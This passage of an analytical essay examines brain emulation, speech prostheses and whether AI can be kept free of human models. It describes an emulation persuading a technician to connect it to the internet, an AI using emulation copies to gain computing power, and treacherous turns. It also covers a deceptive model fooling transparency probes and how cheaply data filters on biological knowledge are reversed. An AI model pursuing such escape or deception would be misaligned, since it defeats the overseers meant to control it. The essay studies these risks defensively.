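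Accuracy has since improved a lot. Comparing studies takes care because a text output may be an exact transcription, a choice from a list or a paraphrase of the meaning (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*). For exact transcription of recorded data, *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates of 3.6% and 3.9% on two sets of T15's sentences and 6.9% on T12's. Its system builds a pretrained language model into the decoder itself.

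In live use, T15's prosthesis reached 99.2% word accuracy when he repeated sentences from a screen. Decoding his own conversation was harder. Over nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, and he rated 53.3% as completely correct without any corrections. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. That was good enough for him to keep a full-time job. Paradromics, a company developing a fully implanted device, says its first user has also moved from set sentences to free speech, including a phone call with her grandchildren.

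T15 was trying to speak throughout this work. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same kind of implant could decode words that people only imagine saying. Inner speech produced motor cortex activity that resembled a weaker version of the activity during attempted speech. When three participants imagined set sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the system got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. For the two who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

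Kunz and colleagues also tested whether they could decode inner speech that participants hadn't been told to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, with no instruction to count in words. A decoder restricted to numbers produced numbers that tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were counting silently. When the researchers asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. Current implants can therefore pick up some private verbal thought during repetitive, predictable tasks, but they can't transcribe free thinking.

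The study tested two safeguards. In the first, researchers trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked well on recorded data but still needs a live test. In the second, an inner-speech decoder stayed locked until the user thought of a keyword, and the system handled this correctly 98.75% of the time.

A developer could try to split the work on a speech prosthesis so that a science-only AI designs the electrodes and the phoneme decoder, and a hospital adds an ordinary language model later. The AI's share would then look like a study of how the brain moves the mouth. The split would keep the language model's knowledge of people out of the AI's work, but Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance. The AI would also need sentences to train on. T15 produced almost two million words with his system,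 which saved everything he said except when he switched on a privacy mode, and used the sentences he confirmed as correct for training.

### Substitutes for patients' reports

For much of medicine, an AI could develop treatments without patients' answers if laboratories gave it animals, tissue cultures or surrogate markers (measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about). In the Delphi-2M study, a blood marker called HbA1c predicted diabetes better than the model did with a person's whole medical history. An AI working on diabetes could target blood sugar and learn very little about anyone's life.

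An AI can do part of pain research without modeling humans. If biologists already know that a certain channel in pain-sensing nerves carries the signal, the AI can look for a molecule that blocks the channel in cultured cells and be scored on the electric current through it. People can run the human trial themselves and withhold the patients' pain ratings from the AI. But pain can persist when the nerve isn't firing, and a molecule that works perfectly in cultured cells may do nothing for patients with such pain.

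Depression has no comparable marker, so researchers rely more on animal behaviour. In one common test, they put a rat in water and time how long it struggles before it floats. Many antidepressants make rats struggle for longer, but so do stimulants that only make them more active. A weak search might still turn up useful drugs this way. A strong optimiser would be at least as likely to find a compound that only makes rats more active as one that treats depression, because both can make rats struggle for longer.

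Blood pressure is also a surrogate, since patients care about strokes and heart attacks, but researchers can check it against events that hospitals record. For depression and chronic pain, the final check is the patient's own account. The knee X-ray network estimates pain from an image, but it has to be trained on examples labeled for pain, and if patients supplied those labels, its estimates still depend on their accounts.

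Substitutes are therefore most useful for keeping reports away from the AI while people continue to use those reports. Psychiatrists could choose a biological target and describe it to the AI only in terms of receptors and cells, much as neuroscientists might translate an emulation's failures into physiology. This approach would work only as well as the psychiatrists' theory of depression, which doesn't yet work very well.

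Animal data can replace less of the human data needed for speech prostheses. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a decoder whose first stage was trained on recordings from more than one species, then adapted to human speech. The complete system reduced word errors to 10.22%, from 24.69% for the previous comparable method, but it also used an audio language model, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the animal data. Animal recordings can help a network learn general features of neural recordings, but examples of someone trying to say a sentence have to come from humans, and only the patient can confirm that the decoded sentence is the one she meant.

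## Which dangers of human models return with an emulation

An AI that knows nothing about psychology could produce either a new blood-pressure drug or an emulated woman, but the emulation is much riskier. The table applies the four reasons for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* to four systems.

| System | Less independent audits | Worse bugs, including manipulation | Mind crime | Unexpected agents |
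|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner designer | Little risk | Little risk | Little risk, unless it tests designs on simulated brains | Little risk |
| Mechanistic simulation of a human brain | Serious if the AI can consult the emulation | Serious if the AI can consult the emulation | Serious | The emulation is an agent by design |
| Learned predictor of brain activity | Grows as it learns about judgement | Grows as it learns about decisions | Unclear | Small risk |
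| Therapy designer | Serious if patients' reports are the score | Serious if patients' reports are the score | Little risk, unless it tests drugs on simulated patients | Little risk |

The scanner designer does best because people can audit it with artificial tissue whose wiring they already know, so nobody has to judge whether a scan looks right. An emulation makes audits harder. An AI that can run the emulated woman in private can show her one transit design after another until she approves, without any theory of why she approves. Human reviewers who think like her will probably approve too, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. But if the AI has no access to her, she could join the reviewers.

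The argument about bugs applies only partly to therapies, because a drug-designing AI whose objective had the wrong sign would look for poisons, and it would need only knowledge of chemistry to find them.

### Mind crime without psychological knowledge

An AI needs usable information about the woman to manipulate her, but it could mistreat an emulation of her just by running it. Suppose an AI applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to her connectome on a sealed computer, and nobody reads the output. The AI can't manipulate anyone with what it has, but if the emulation is conscious and its simulated body is in pain, the AI is hurting someone. Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, could help a manipulator, but it has no equations for neurons and is a weaker candidate for sharing a human's capacity to suffer.

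The restriction may even make mind crime harder to prevent. An AI with no concept of distress won't recognise it, and might report normal firing rates while the emulated woman is panicking. People would have to watch for distress themselves, or give the AI a list of physiological warning signs and tell it to stop the simulation when they appear.

### Whether an emulation could suffer

Bostrom's concern about mind crime assumes substrate independence, the view that any physical system that carries out the right computations can have experiences, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues from two premises that some possible AIs would deserve about as much moral consideration as humans. The first is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. The second is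 that there could be AIs that don't differ from humans in any relevant way. The argument is valid, so a critic has to find a relevant difference, and the obvious candidate for an emulation is that it isn't conscious.

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for a mind. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce correct answers in Chinese, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of neural firing but leaves out whatever in the biology produces understanding. Supporters of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, also doubt that an ordinary computer running an emulation would be conscious. They hold that consciousness depends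 on how a system's physical parts, such as a chip's circuits, affect one another, rather than on the program the system runs.

A common reply to Searle is that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man operating it doesn't. An AI that runs an emulation without knowing anything about people is in much the same position as the man. If the reply is right, the operator's ignorance is no evidence in either case that the system isn't suffering.

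Even if we knew whether an emulation was conscious, we might not know what we owe it. Some philosophers deny that consciousness is necessary for moral status, others hold that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong regard these debates as wide open.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. As BioEdge explains it, researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the original's mental properties and treat it accordingly. They could then do to an emulated mouse only what they could justify doing to a real one. In a forum thread about the draft, *Ethics of brain emulation*, one reader complained that it discussed suffering in software without defining suffering. The draft concedes that nobody yet understands suffering well. But the principle doesn't need a definition,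 since people already protect laboratory mice without one.

This policy seems sensible under uncertainty. If emulated mice feel nothing, researchers lose some convenience, but if the mice do feel pain and researchers ignore it, a laboratory could easily repeat a painful experiment thousands of times.

### Failed, partial and restarted emulations

The analogy is less helpful when an emulation goes wrong, because no original has the same faults. Bradley and Saad describe Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has emotions and disjointed thoughts. Making her coherent takes roughly another million years of trial and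 error.

A project that tunes an emulation by trial and error may well pass through stages like those in Emma's story, though Bradley and Saad don't offer it as a prediction. The middle stage is perhaps the worst, because Emma may be able to suffer but unable to say so. Sandberg raises a similar case in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* and asks whether to switch such an emulation off or store it indefinitely. Storage seems better if someone might later repair it, since a saved file that isn't running presumably feels nothing.

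The harm of restarting an emulation is harder to judge. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that an emulation destroyed and restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, which seems less bad than ordinary death because it loses only its recent memories. Suppose the operator tries 500 ways of asking the woman for a password and restores her after each. If every attempt lasts ten minutes, she goes through about 83 hours of questioning and never remembers more than ten minutes of it. Losing those memories may be a small harm, but she still experienced any distress the questioning caused.

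Some partial emulations would need constant restarting. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects early projects to produce snapshots that behave like a person for a limited number of seconds. To get an hour's work from a snapshot that lasts 30 seconds, a company would have to start it at least 120 times and pass the notes from each run to the next.

The number of neurons in a partial emulation is a poor guide to whether it deserves protection. CyberChild, an infant simulated by the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but it connected many regions. Far larger simulations have modeled a single generic piece of cortex.

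A successful emulation could suffer too. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that copying all of a brain's functions means copying its capacity for mental illness. A developer who removed that capacity would no longer have a faithful copy. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* holds that creators have some moral reason to create whichever possible being is likely to have the best life, and that they must provide fairly for it. Fair provision for an emulation would presumably include computing time and psychiatric care.

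Mind crime may also extend to learned predictors. A commenter in the thread on Sandberg's draft suggests that even a purely statistical simulation of someone's behaviour, if precise enough, would contain whatever matters about pleasure and suffering, spread across many variables. This is hard to rule out, but today's predictors are poor candidates. A network that assigns a 90% probability to someone being in pain isn't obviously in pain itself. TRIBE v2, for example, also doesn't track a viewer's earlier brain activity, so it has little resembling a continuing mind.

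### The emulation as an agent

The agents that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about would appear by accident, but a laboratory would build an emulated human on purpose, so its staff would at least know where the agent is. But the emulated person would have aims of her own. She might want to talk to her brother, avoid the next reset or get out of the laboratory, and she would have a lifetime of practice at persuading people. Even if the AI that wrote her software contained no human model, she could talk a technician into connecting her to the internet, because a rule against human models in that AI doesn't limit what the emulation does.

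An AI without social skills could use those of an emulated woman. It could run many copies of her, send the messages they write, and keep sending whichever kind gained it more computing power. An outsider who stole a copy could also threaten to hurt it unless the woman's brother did what they asked.

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* holds creators responsible for a being's actions to the extent that they controlled what sort of being it was, but it also holds a competent moral agent fully responsible for its own actions. On these principles, a laboratory that chose whom to scan would share responsibility with her if she deceived the technician.

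The usual precautions against a dangerous agent are to confine it, watch it, test it under false pretences and change its goals. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company does all of this to Emma. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped and offers her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her parameters. It also attaches stress or fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. These methods may make Emma safer to release, but using them on a human would be gravely wrong. Making an emulation less dangerous as an agent therefore tends to increase the risk of mind crime. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, though they don't rule out doing it ethically.

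### Trusting a person over an unfamiliar AI

One could avoid much of that treatment by emulating someone trustworthy. Daniel Eth's paper *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* compares three ways to reach human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a particular person. Eth prefers emulation to come first, because an emulated person would keep human safeguards such as compassion. He expects the more powerful from-scratch AI to follow anyway, but thinks emulated people could manage its arrival more safely than we could, partly because they would think faster.

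Despite its title, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also says that a true emulation would be more or less aligned with human values, and that running one would probably be worth the risk, given the danger from other AI.

Emulating the woman is attractive because people may have known her for forty years, and nobody has such a record of a new AI. But that record only shows how she behaved when she had ordinary powers and needed other people. Another commenter on the essay points out that humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. Emulations that enhanced themselves would be more powerful than any past elite. The essay warns that someone who modifies her own mind could damage her values by accident.

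Relying on copies of one trusted person also removes the common safeguard of requiring different people to agree. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of abusing great power. If three different people must agree before using it, and their failings are independent, the chance that all three would abuse it is 0.1%. With three copies of the same person, the chance stays close to 10%.

The case for trusting her also assumes that the copy preserves whatever made the original safe. According to the essay, many features of the brain are each necessary for humane values, so an emulation could be intelligent and still lack one of them. Checking an emulation against a sealed list of memories wouldn't reveal the loss, since the copy could remember every item and still lack her compassion.

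### Transfer of brain research into AI design

Research towards brain emulation could make AI more dangerous even if nobody ever ran an emulation, because it might first produce AI that is only loosely based on the brain. Eth reports Bostrom's argument that this kind of AI is less safe than either an emulation or AI built from scratch. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen values, and it would lack the safeguards that come with copying a whole person.

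*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the same objection to partial emulations, and claims that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would be quite bad. An emulation project might also make its results less human by using machine learning, because it's much easier to find a part that works than the one humans have. If the project can't work out how neurons change over hours and trains an artificial network to fill the gap, the emulation might match the woman for 30 seconds and then drift away from her because the network learns differently. Kumar and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion about human models in general. They think developers should make very good ones if human models are a good idea, and none otherwise.

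As a remedy, Eth proposes developing nanoscale probes to record activity from inside a living brain. He argues that emulation probably needs such probes because much of the brain's processing happens within cells, and that developing them would favour emulation over brain-inspired AI. If the essay's argument is right, though, better recordings would also help anyone who wanted to copy only the brain's useful parts.

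Several commenters doubt that the transfer matters much. One says AI companies are already improving their systems without help from emulation, and another says progress in AI not inspired by brains is very rapid. The essay's author answers that the plan to use emulations against dangerous AI assumes they could do something existing AI can't. If so, the project must put that ability into a computer before it finishes, and others could then take it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations for that purpose, but it has less force against someone who wants them only for medical research.

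The most detailed reply is a defence of connectomics. Its author thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that a connectome would reveal little about it that tens of thousands of papers haven't already covered, because a map records what a brain has learned, not how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so the work would take centuries at that rate, and connectomes could show which groups to study first. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, which could offer clues to designing better reward functions for AI. An AI whose rewards copied human social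 drives would arguably contain a human model by design.

The defence works better for scanning than for functionalization, which includes the rules by which synapses change. Those rules are part of how a brain works out something new, and the defender of connectomics wants to keep that knowledge from AI developers more than any other. The no-human-models restriction would allow the work because researchers can study the rules in mice. But the essay's author points out to another commenter that someone else could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex and train the result.

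## Keeping psychological knowledge out and checking for it

A rule against human models is useful only if someone can tell when a system breaks it. Garrabrant based his case on this in the debate that Bensinger published. Suppose overseers can partly read what a powerful AI is computing. If developers allow harmless reasoning about people, overseers have to tell it apart from manipulation, although both draw on the same knowledge of what people believe and want. If developers forbid all modelling of people, overseers only have to tell reasoning about people apart from reasoning about physics.

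Garrabrant thought 20 years of serious work might produce tools that could separate superintelligent reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans. He had no hope of separating an AI that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. He thought an AI could also drift from helping to manipulating, but his argument didn't depend on that. Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about the tools. For example, overseers might look for a "deception neuron" or check what the system would have done in other circumstances.

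Garrabrant accepted that a system that has to discover reasoning without learning it from people might reason in an alien way. Overseers would then have a simpler line to draw, but the system itself would be harder to understand. He thought the two kinds of risk were too different to compare directly and wanted people to work on both.

### Where human neurons fall

Reasoning about human neurons falls between reasoning about physics and reasoning about people. Suppose an AI studies how synapses in a woman's amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, strengthen after a shock. An overseer inspecting the AI would see calculations about receptors and calcium, but those calculations may also track what will frighten her, since a predictor can form belief states about hidden causes that nobody asked it to track.

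Developers could forbid the AI to reason about human neurons, which is a simple rule but would end the project. If they allow such reasoning, overseers have to separate cell biology from human psychology, which is uncomfortably close to the task Garrabrant wanted to spare them.

Alarms also become less informative. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the AI seems to be reasoning about humans, and wrongly flags one step in a thousand. Over a million steps of pure physics, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, which a team could check by hand. If half the steps concern human neurons and the monitor flags them all, it raises about 500,000 alarms, and the team could easily miss the few that involve manipulation.

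Developers who follow Shah's suggestion and also exclude reasoning about agents in general may have to exclude even mouse research. A mouse that learns which lever brings food is an agent, and explaining how its neurons learn from reward means explaining part of how agents work. Under that restriction, an AI could map the mouse's synapses but couldn't study what many of them are for.

### Ways to separate the work

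Developers who can't rely on reading the AI's reasoning could restrict the data it receives. They could train it only on animal tissue and let people apply the finished tools to human tissue. This should work for much of the scanning, although tools built for mice may need some retraining for humans. It works less well for anything mice lack. If the simulated language areas of a human brain don't work, more mouse data probably won't help developers find out why.

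They could also divide the project among narrow tools, so that one network aligns images, another traces cells and a third finds synapses. None of these tools needs information about the others' tasks. But someone has to combine the results and decide what to try next. If people do this, the project moves only as fast as they can work and gets little help from AI with its hardest problems. If a general AI does it, it has access to everything the tools produce, and datasets that separately reveal nothing about a person may reveal one of that person's choices when combined.

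Stating the work as physics or mathematics would let a general AI help without telling it what the work is for. Garrabrant suggested that developers might specify a problem as they would the game of Go, by supplying a decent physics simulation and a goal, and Hobson proposed a general solver for differential equations. This suits problems such as designing a better microscope lens, but it suits emulation badly because an emulation is also a set of differential equations. If an operator gives the solver the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the woman's connectome, solving them means running her. Removing her name from the file changes neither the risk of mind crime nor what the solver could learn from the output.

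People also leave information about themselves in the problems they pose. When Garrabrant imagined training an AI on people who strictly follow a procedure, Hobson objected that there would be "side channels", ways for information about those people to leak into their answers. Garrabrant conceded this in theory but thought an AI might monitor itself for such leaks and achieve something great before they caused trouble. That seems reasonable if the equations are about lenses, but the content of equations about brains reveals far more about people than the phrasing does.

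Finally, the AI could stop work before the emulation starts, and people could run and question the emulation themselves. This keeps the AI from learning the woman's answers, but only if people can also find and repair the emulation's faults, which the validation problem makes doubtful. People would also have to keep up with what they are running. Hobson suggested letting uploaded safety researchers work in a virtual village for a hundred years while five minutes pass outside. At that speed, twenty years pass in the village while someone outside reads a message for one minute. The operators would soon want an AI to monitor the village, and an AI that can tell whether a community of researchers is honest and sane has to model humans.

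Joe Collman, another audience member, worried that the people inside such a scheme might do what they thought best rather than what the operators asked. Separating the AI from the emulation does not help with this, because the people are the part that is supposed to understand humans.

### What filtering has achieved

All these separations depend on keeping some knowledge out of an AI, and researchers have tested how well that works for dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning fairly harmless facts that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used an existing language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They trained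 models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

When the test scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the excluded subject, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models that had learned the facts and then received a safety treatment to suppress them. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't teach the filtered models the excluded subject, but it quickly undid the suppression in the other models.

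The filter gave no protection when the facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and showed the models the summary along with the question. The filtered models answered well because they could read the facts they lacked in the summaries. Adding a safety treatment helped, but it stopped helping when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries.

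Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used a simpler filter for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the model on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs from every domain of life, but not on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The trained model was poor at predicting the sequences of those viruses. For proteins from viruses that infect people, its scores had no correlation with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect those proteins. Arc Institute's March 2026 progress report, *Evo 2*, says the exclusion is still in place and that the model's output was "effectively random" when testers tried to get harmful viral proteins from it.

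Nobody trained a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so these results don't show how much the filter took away. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with ESM-2, a family of protein models, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the proteins and others without the viral ones, and measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models gained only 36% as much accuracy on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did, but 99% as much on other proteins. Increasing the model's size therefore didn't fully make up for the missing viral data.

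Training on the excluded proteins restored almost all the performance lost to the filter, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think finding such text may be the real obstacle, since the public dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Protein sequences are mostly public, so that obstacle doesn't protect a filter on them.

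Training on permitted data restored some of the missing knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training. But removing some families of virus barely harmed predictions about the rest, so the models hadn't learned much about one family from another. This suggests that an AI trained on mice can learn something about humans from permitted data, but may be left with large gaps. Proteins are a loose analogy for minds, however, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on brains.

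### When the excluded subject is psychology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick.

Psychological knowledge is spread across many kinds of text, unlike a precise fact that may appear in only a few specialist papers. A model can learn from novels, court reports, product reviews and arguments about football that people resent being lied to. A list of forbidden words would have to include "want", "think" and "believe", which also appear in chemistry papers, as in "we believe the samples were contaminated".

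A filter with a small error rate would also leave in a lot of psychological information. Suppose 90% of a 550-billion-token collection contains information about how people think, and a filter removes 99% of that. About 5 billion of those tokens would remain, 16 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the excluded biology. Anyone who wanted to put the psychology back deliberately could use books from a public library instead of a $200,000 dataset.

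Teaching false psychology instead doesn't look promising. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding incorrect biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some cases the models even scored higher on the excluded subject, perhaps because the false documents still taught them which concepts are related. Similarly, documents claiming that people love being insulted would still teach an AI that people have feelings about what others say.

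A more realistic approach would be to start with nothing and add only data that developers have a reason to trust, such as DNA, protein structures, images of animal tissue and simulated physics. Evo 2 shows that a model can learn a good deal this way. It had no human text in its training data, but it can predict which mutations in a human gene are likely to cause disease. According to Arc Institute, Breslow and colleagues found that it could also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, and did so better than text models of similar size.

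The ability to learn from its prompt makes a science-only AI more plausible, but it also makes psychological knowledge harder to keep out. A model trained without psychology could still learn it if an operator later showed it a few hundred of the emulated woman's answers. Developers would therefore have to control what the AI receives for as long as they use it.

### Probing for a concept

Someone in the audience at the debate asked how anyone would sort the generalisations that a network learns into those that model humans and those that don't. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a concept from a network's internal activity. To test for fear, for instance, overseers could run the AI on brain recordings from people who were sometimes afraid, with its weights frozen so that it learned nothing from them. For each recording they would save the activity of one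 layer as a list of numbers $h$. They would then train the probe

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

on most of the recordings. Here $w$ contains one weight for each number, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability that the person was afraid. If the probe also works on recordings from people it hasn't seen, and works better than a probe trained on the raw recordings, the AI has made information about fear easier to use.

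A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the AI has no such concept. The concept may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't read, like the choice between tea and coffee in the toy brain. The recordings may not have activated it. Overseers may also have tested for the wrong concept, since the network's variables don't have to match our words for mental states.

Evo 2's outputs suggested that it contained no useful information about how mutations affect human viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on its internal activity, and the probes predicted these effects about as well as a model whose training data included such viruses. Probes learn from labelled examples, so some of this accuracy may have come from the labels rather than from Evo 2. Even so, anyone who tested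 only its outputs would have underestimated how much information it contained.

Tests can also overestimate what a model knows. On the four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove questions that models could answer without reading them. A test of psychological knowledge would need the same care, or an AI might appear to understand people when it was only using patterns in how the test was written.

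More testing helps, but rare lapses are hard to exclude. Suppose the AI reasons about people in 1% of its tasks and a perfect test would always detect it. If overseers check 300 tasks at random, the chance that they find nothing is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 5\%$$

Finding no lapses in 300 tasks is fairly good evidence that the AI's true lapse rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 lapses in a million tasks.

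Overseers can sometimes find a concept in a network without guessing it in advance. Brixi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found features in Evo 2 for the boundaries of genes' coding segments and for parts of protein structure, none of which were labelled in the training data. Biologists could recognise these features because they already knew what to expect in a genome. A psychological feature, such as one for a person being about to give in, would be harder to recognise in an AI that had had no contact with people.

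All of this assumes that the network isn't hiding anything. Hubinger thinks it could be very difficult to make transparency tools that work on a model that is trying to fool them. He would rather build checks into training to prevent deception from developing than look for it in the finished model. Early checks have another advantage for a science-only AI, because an AI that doesn't yet know it has overseers has little reason to hide from them. A probe is therefore more trustworthy before the AI has learned about people than afterwards.

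### Objections from capability and usefulness

Keeping psychology out of the training data may stop mattering once a system is capable enough. Shah objected that a system with goals would seek resources and quickly learn about the people around them. It could then carry out a treacherous turn, behaving well until it can safely betray its operators. Shah said developers can at least hope that an AI trained under close human guidance is really trying to help.

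Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on a science-only AI forever. It would do one job, such as inventing a scanner, and people would then use the result. He accepted that this postpones the problem of getting human values into powerful AI, and Shah was comfortable with that.

The objection is stronger for neuroscience than for physics. A physics AI would have to find out that people exist and then collect evidence about them. An AI that works on emulation may already have a connectome and a simulator, so it could study a person using only what is already on its computer. But the objection depends on the system having goals, which Shah considered a reasonable worry but not a certainty. It hardly applies to a network that only traces neurons through images.

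An AI that knows nothing about people could also be dangerous in other ways. Gurkenglas, the audience member who raised decision theory, pointed out that an AI might attack whoever was running it if it understood that they were an agent, even if it didn't know they were human. An AI may also be able to break into a computer through a software bug without knowing any psychology.

Byrnes doubted that a system unable to interact with people would be useful enough to matter. He said it seemingly couldn't compete with other AI, take over the world or help to solve alignment. Garrabrant admitted that he had no good story for how it could be useful under real physics. He instead imagined a world where solving one mathematical puzzle gives people unlimited computing power. There, a science-only AI could solve the puzzle and people could use the computing power for the rest. So whether such an AI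 is useful depends on which technologies are possible, as well as on how intelligence works.

Ben Pace, the moderator, thought that advanced technology could clearly give someone a large advantage, as nuclear weapons would have done in 1800. Shah found it hard to see how this could happen for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Collman said that even a successful takeover would leave the danger from other AI unchanged. A reader commented under the transcript that companies have every incentive to use whichever method is fastest and cheapest. Hubinger calls part of this problem training competitiveness, meaning whether a team that is ahead could use a method without losing its lead. He also considers doing nothing unacceptable, since it is safe but helps nobody.

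Emulation is probably the best answer to Byrnes, because emulated people could do the work that requires understanding people, but it also makes the restriction hardest to maintain. His doubt is much weaker for medicine. Arc Institute reports that researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that attack only bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked.

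### What laboratories use now

Most of the AI that directly analyses brain tissue and molecules is narrow. The networks that traced the neurons in H01 learned from images and anatomists' corrections, and they can't process text. In drug research, ESM-2 learned from protein sequences and Evo 2 from DNA. Arc Institute's State model learned from experiments on how cells respond to chemical and genetic changes. These systems contain almost no human models, in the sense of models that predict what people would choose.

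General models trained on human text do much of the supporting work. Maiwald and colleagues say they used large language models to write, debug and document their code, draw their figures and check all their results against the data. Arc Institute uses AI agents, presumably built on language models, to find, clean and process single-cell data before other models train on it. Two examples don't establish how common this is, particularly in connectomics, but almost every laboratory writes code and cleans data.

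Some neuroscience tools include a general language model. TRIBE v2 processes dialogue with Llama, and speech prostheses use language models to turn uncertain sounds into words. These tools already break the restriction on psychological knowledge, and removing the language models would make them considerably worse.

For the other tools, the direction of information flow matters more than whether a language model is present. If a language model writes the program that aligns pictures of brain tissue, the program contains very little about anyone's mind, and the network that uses the pictures stays narrow. If a language model runs the tools and reads their results, the combined system has knowledge of psychology from the model's training and a particular person's brain data from the tools. A laboratory could therefore keep its coding assistant and respect much of the restriction, as long as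 the assistant never has access to the human recordings or the connectome, but it couldn't ask the assistant why the emulation isn't working.
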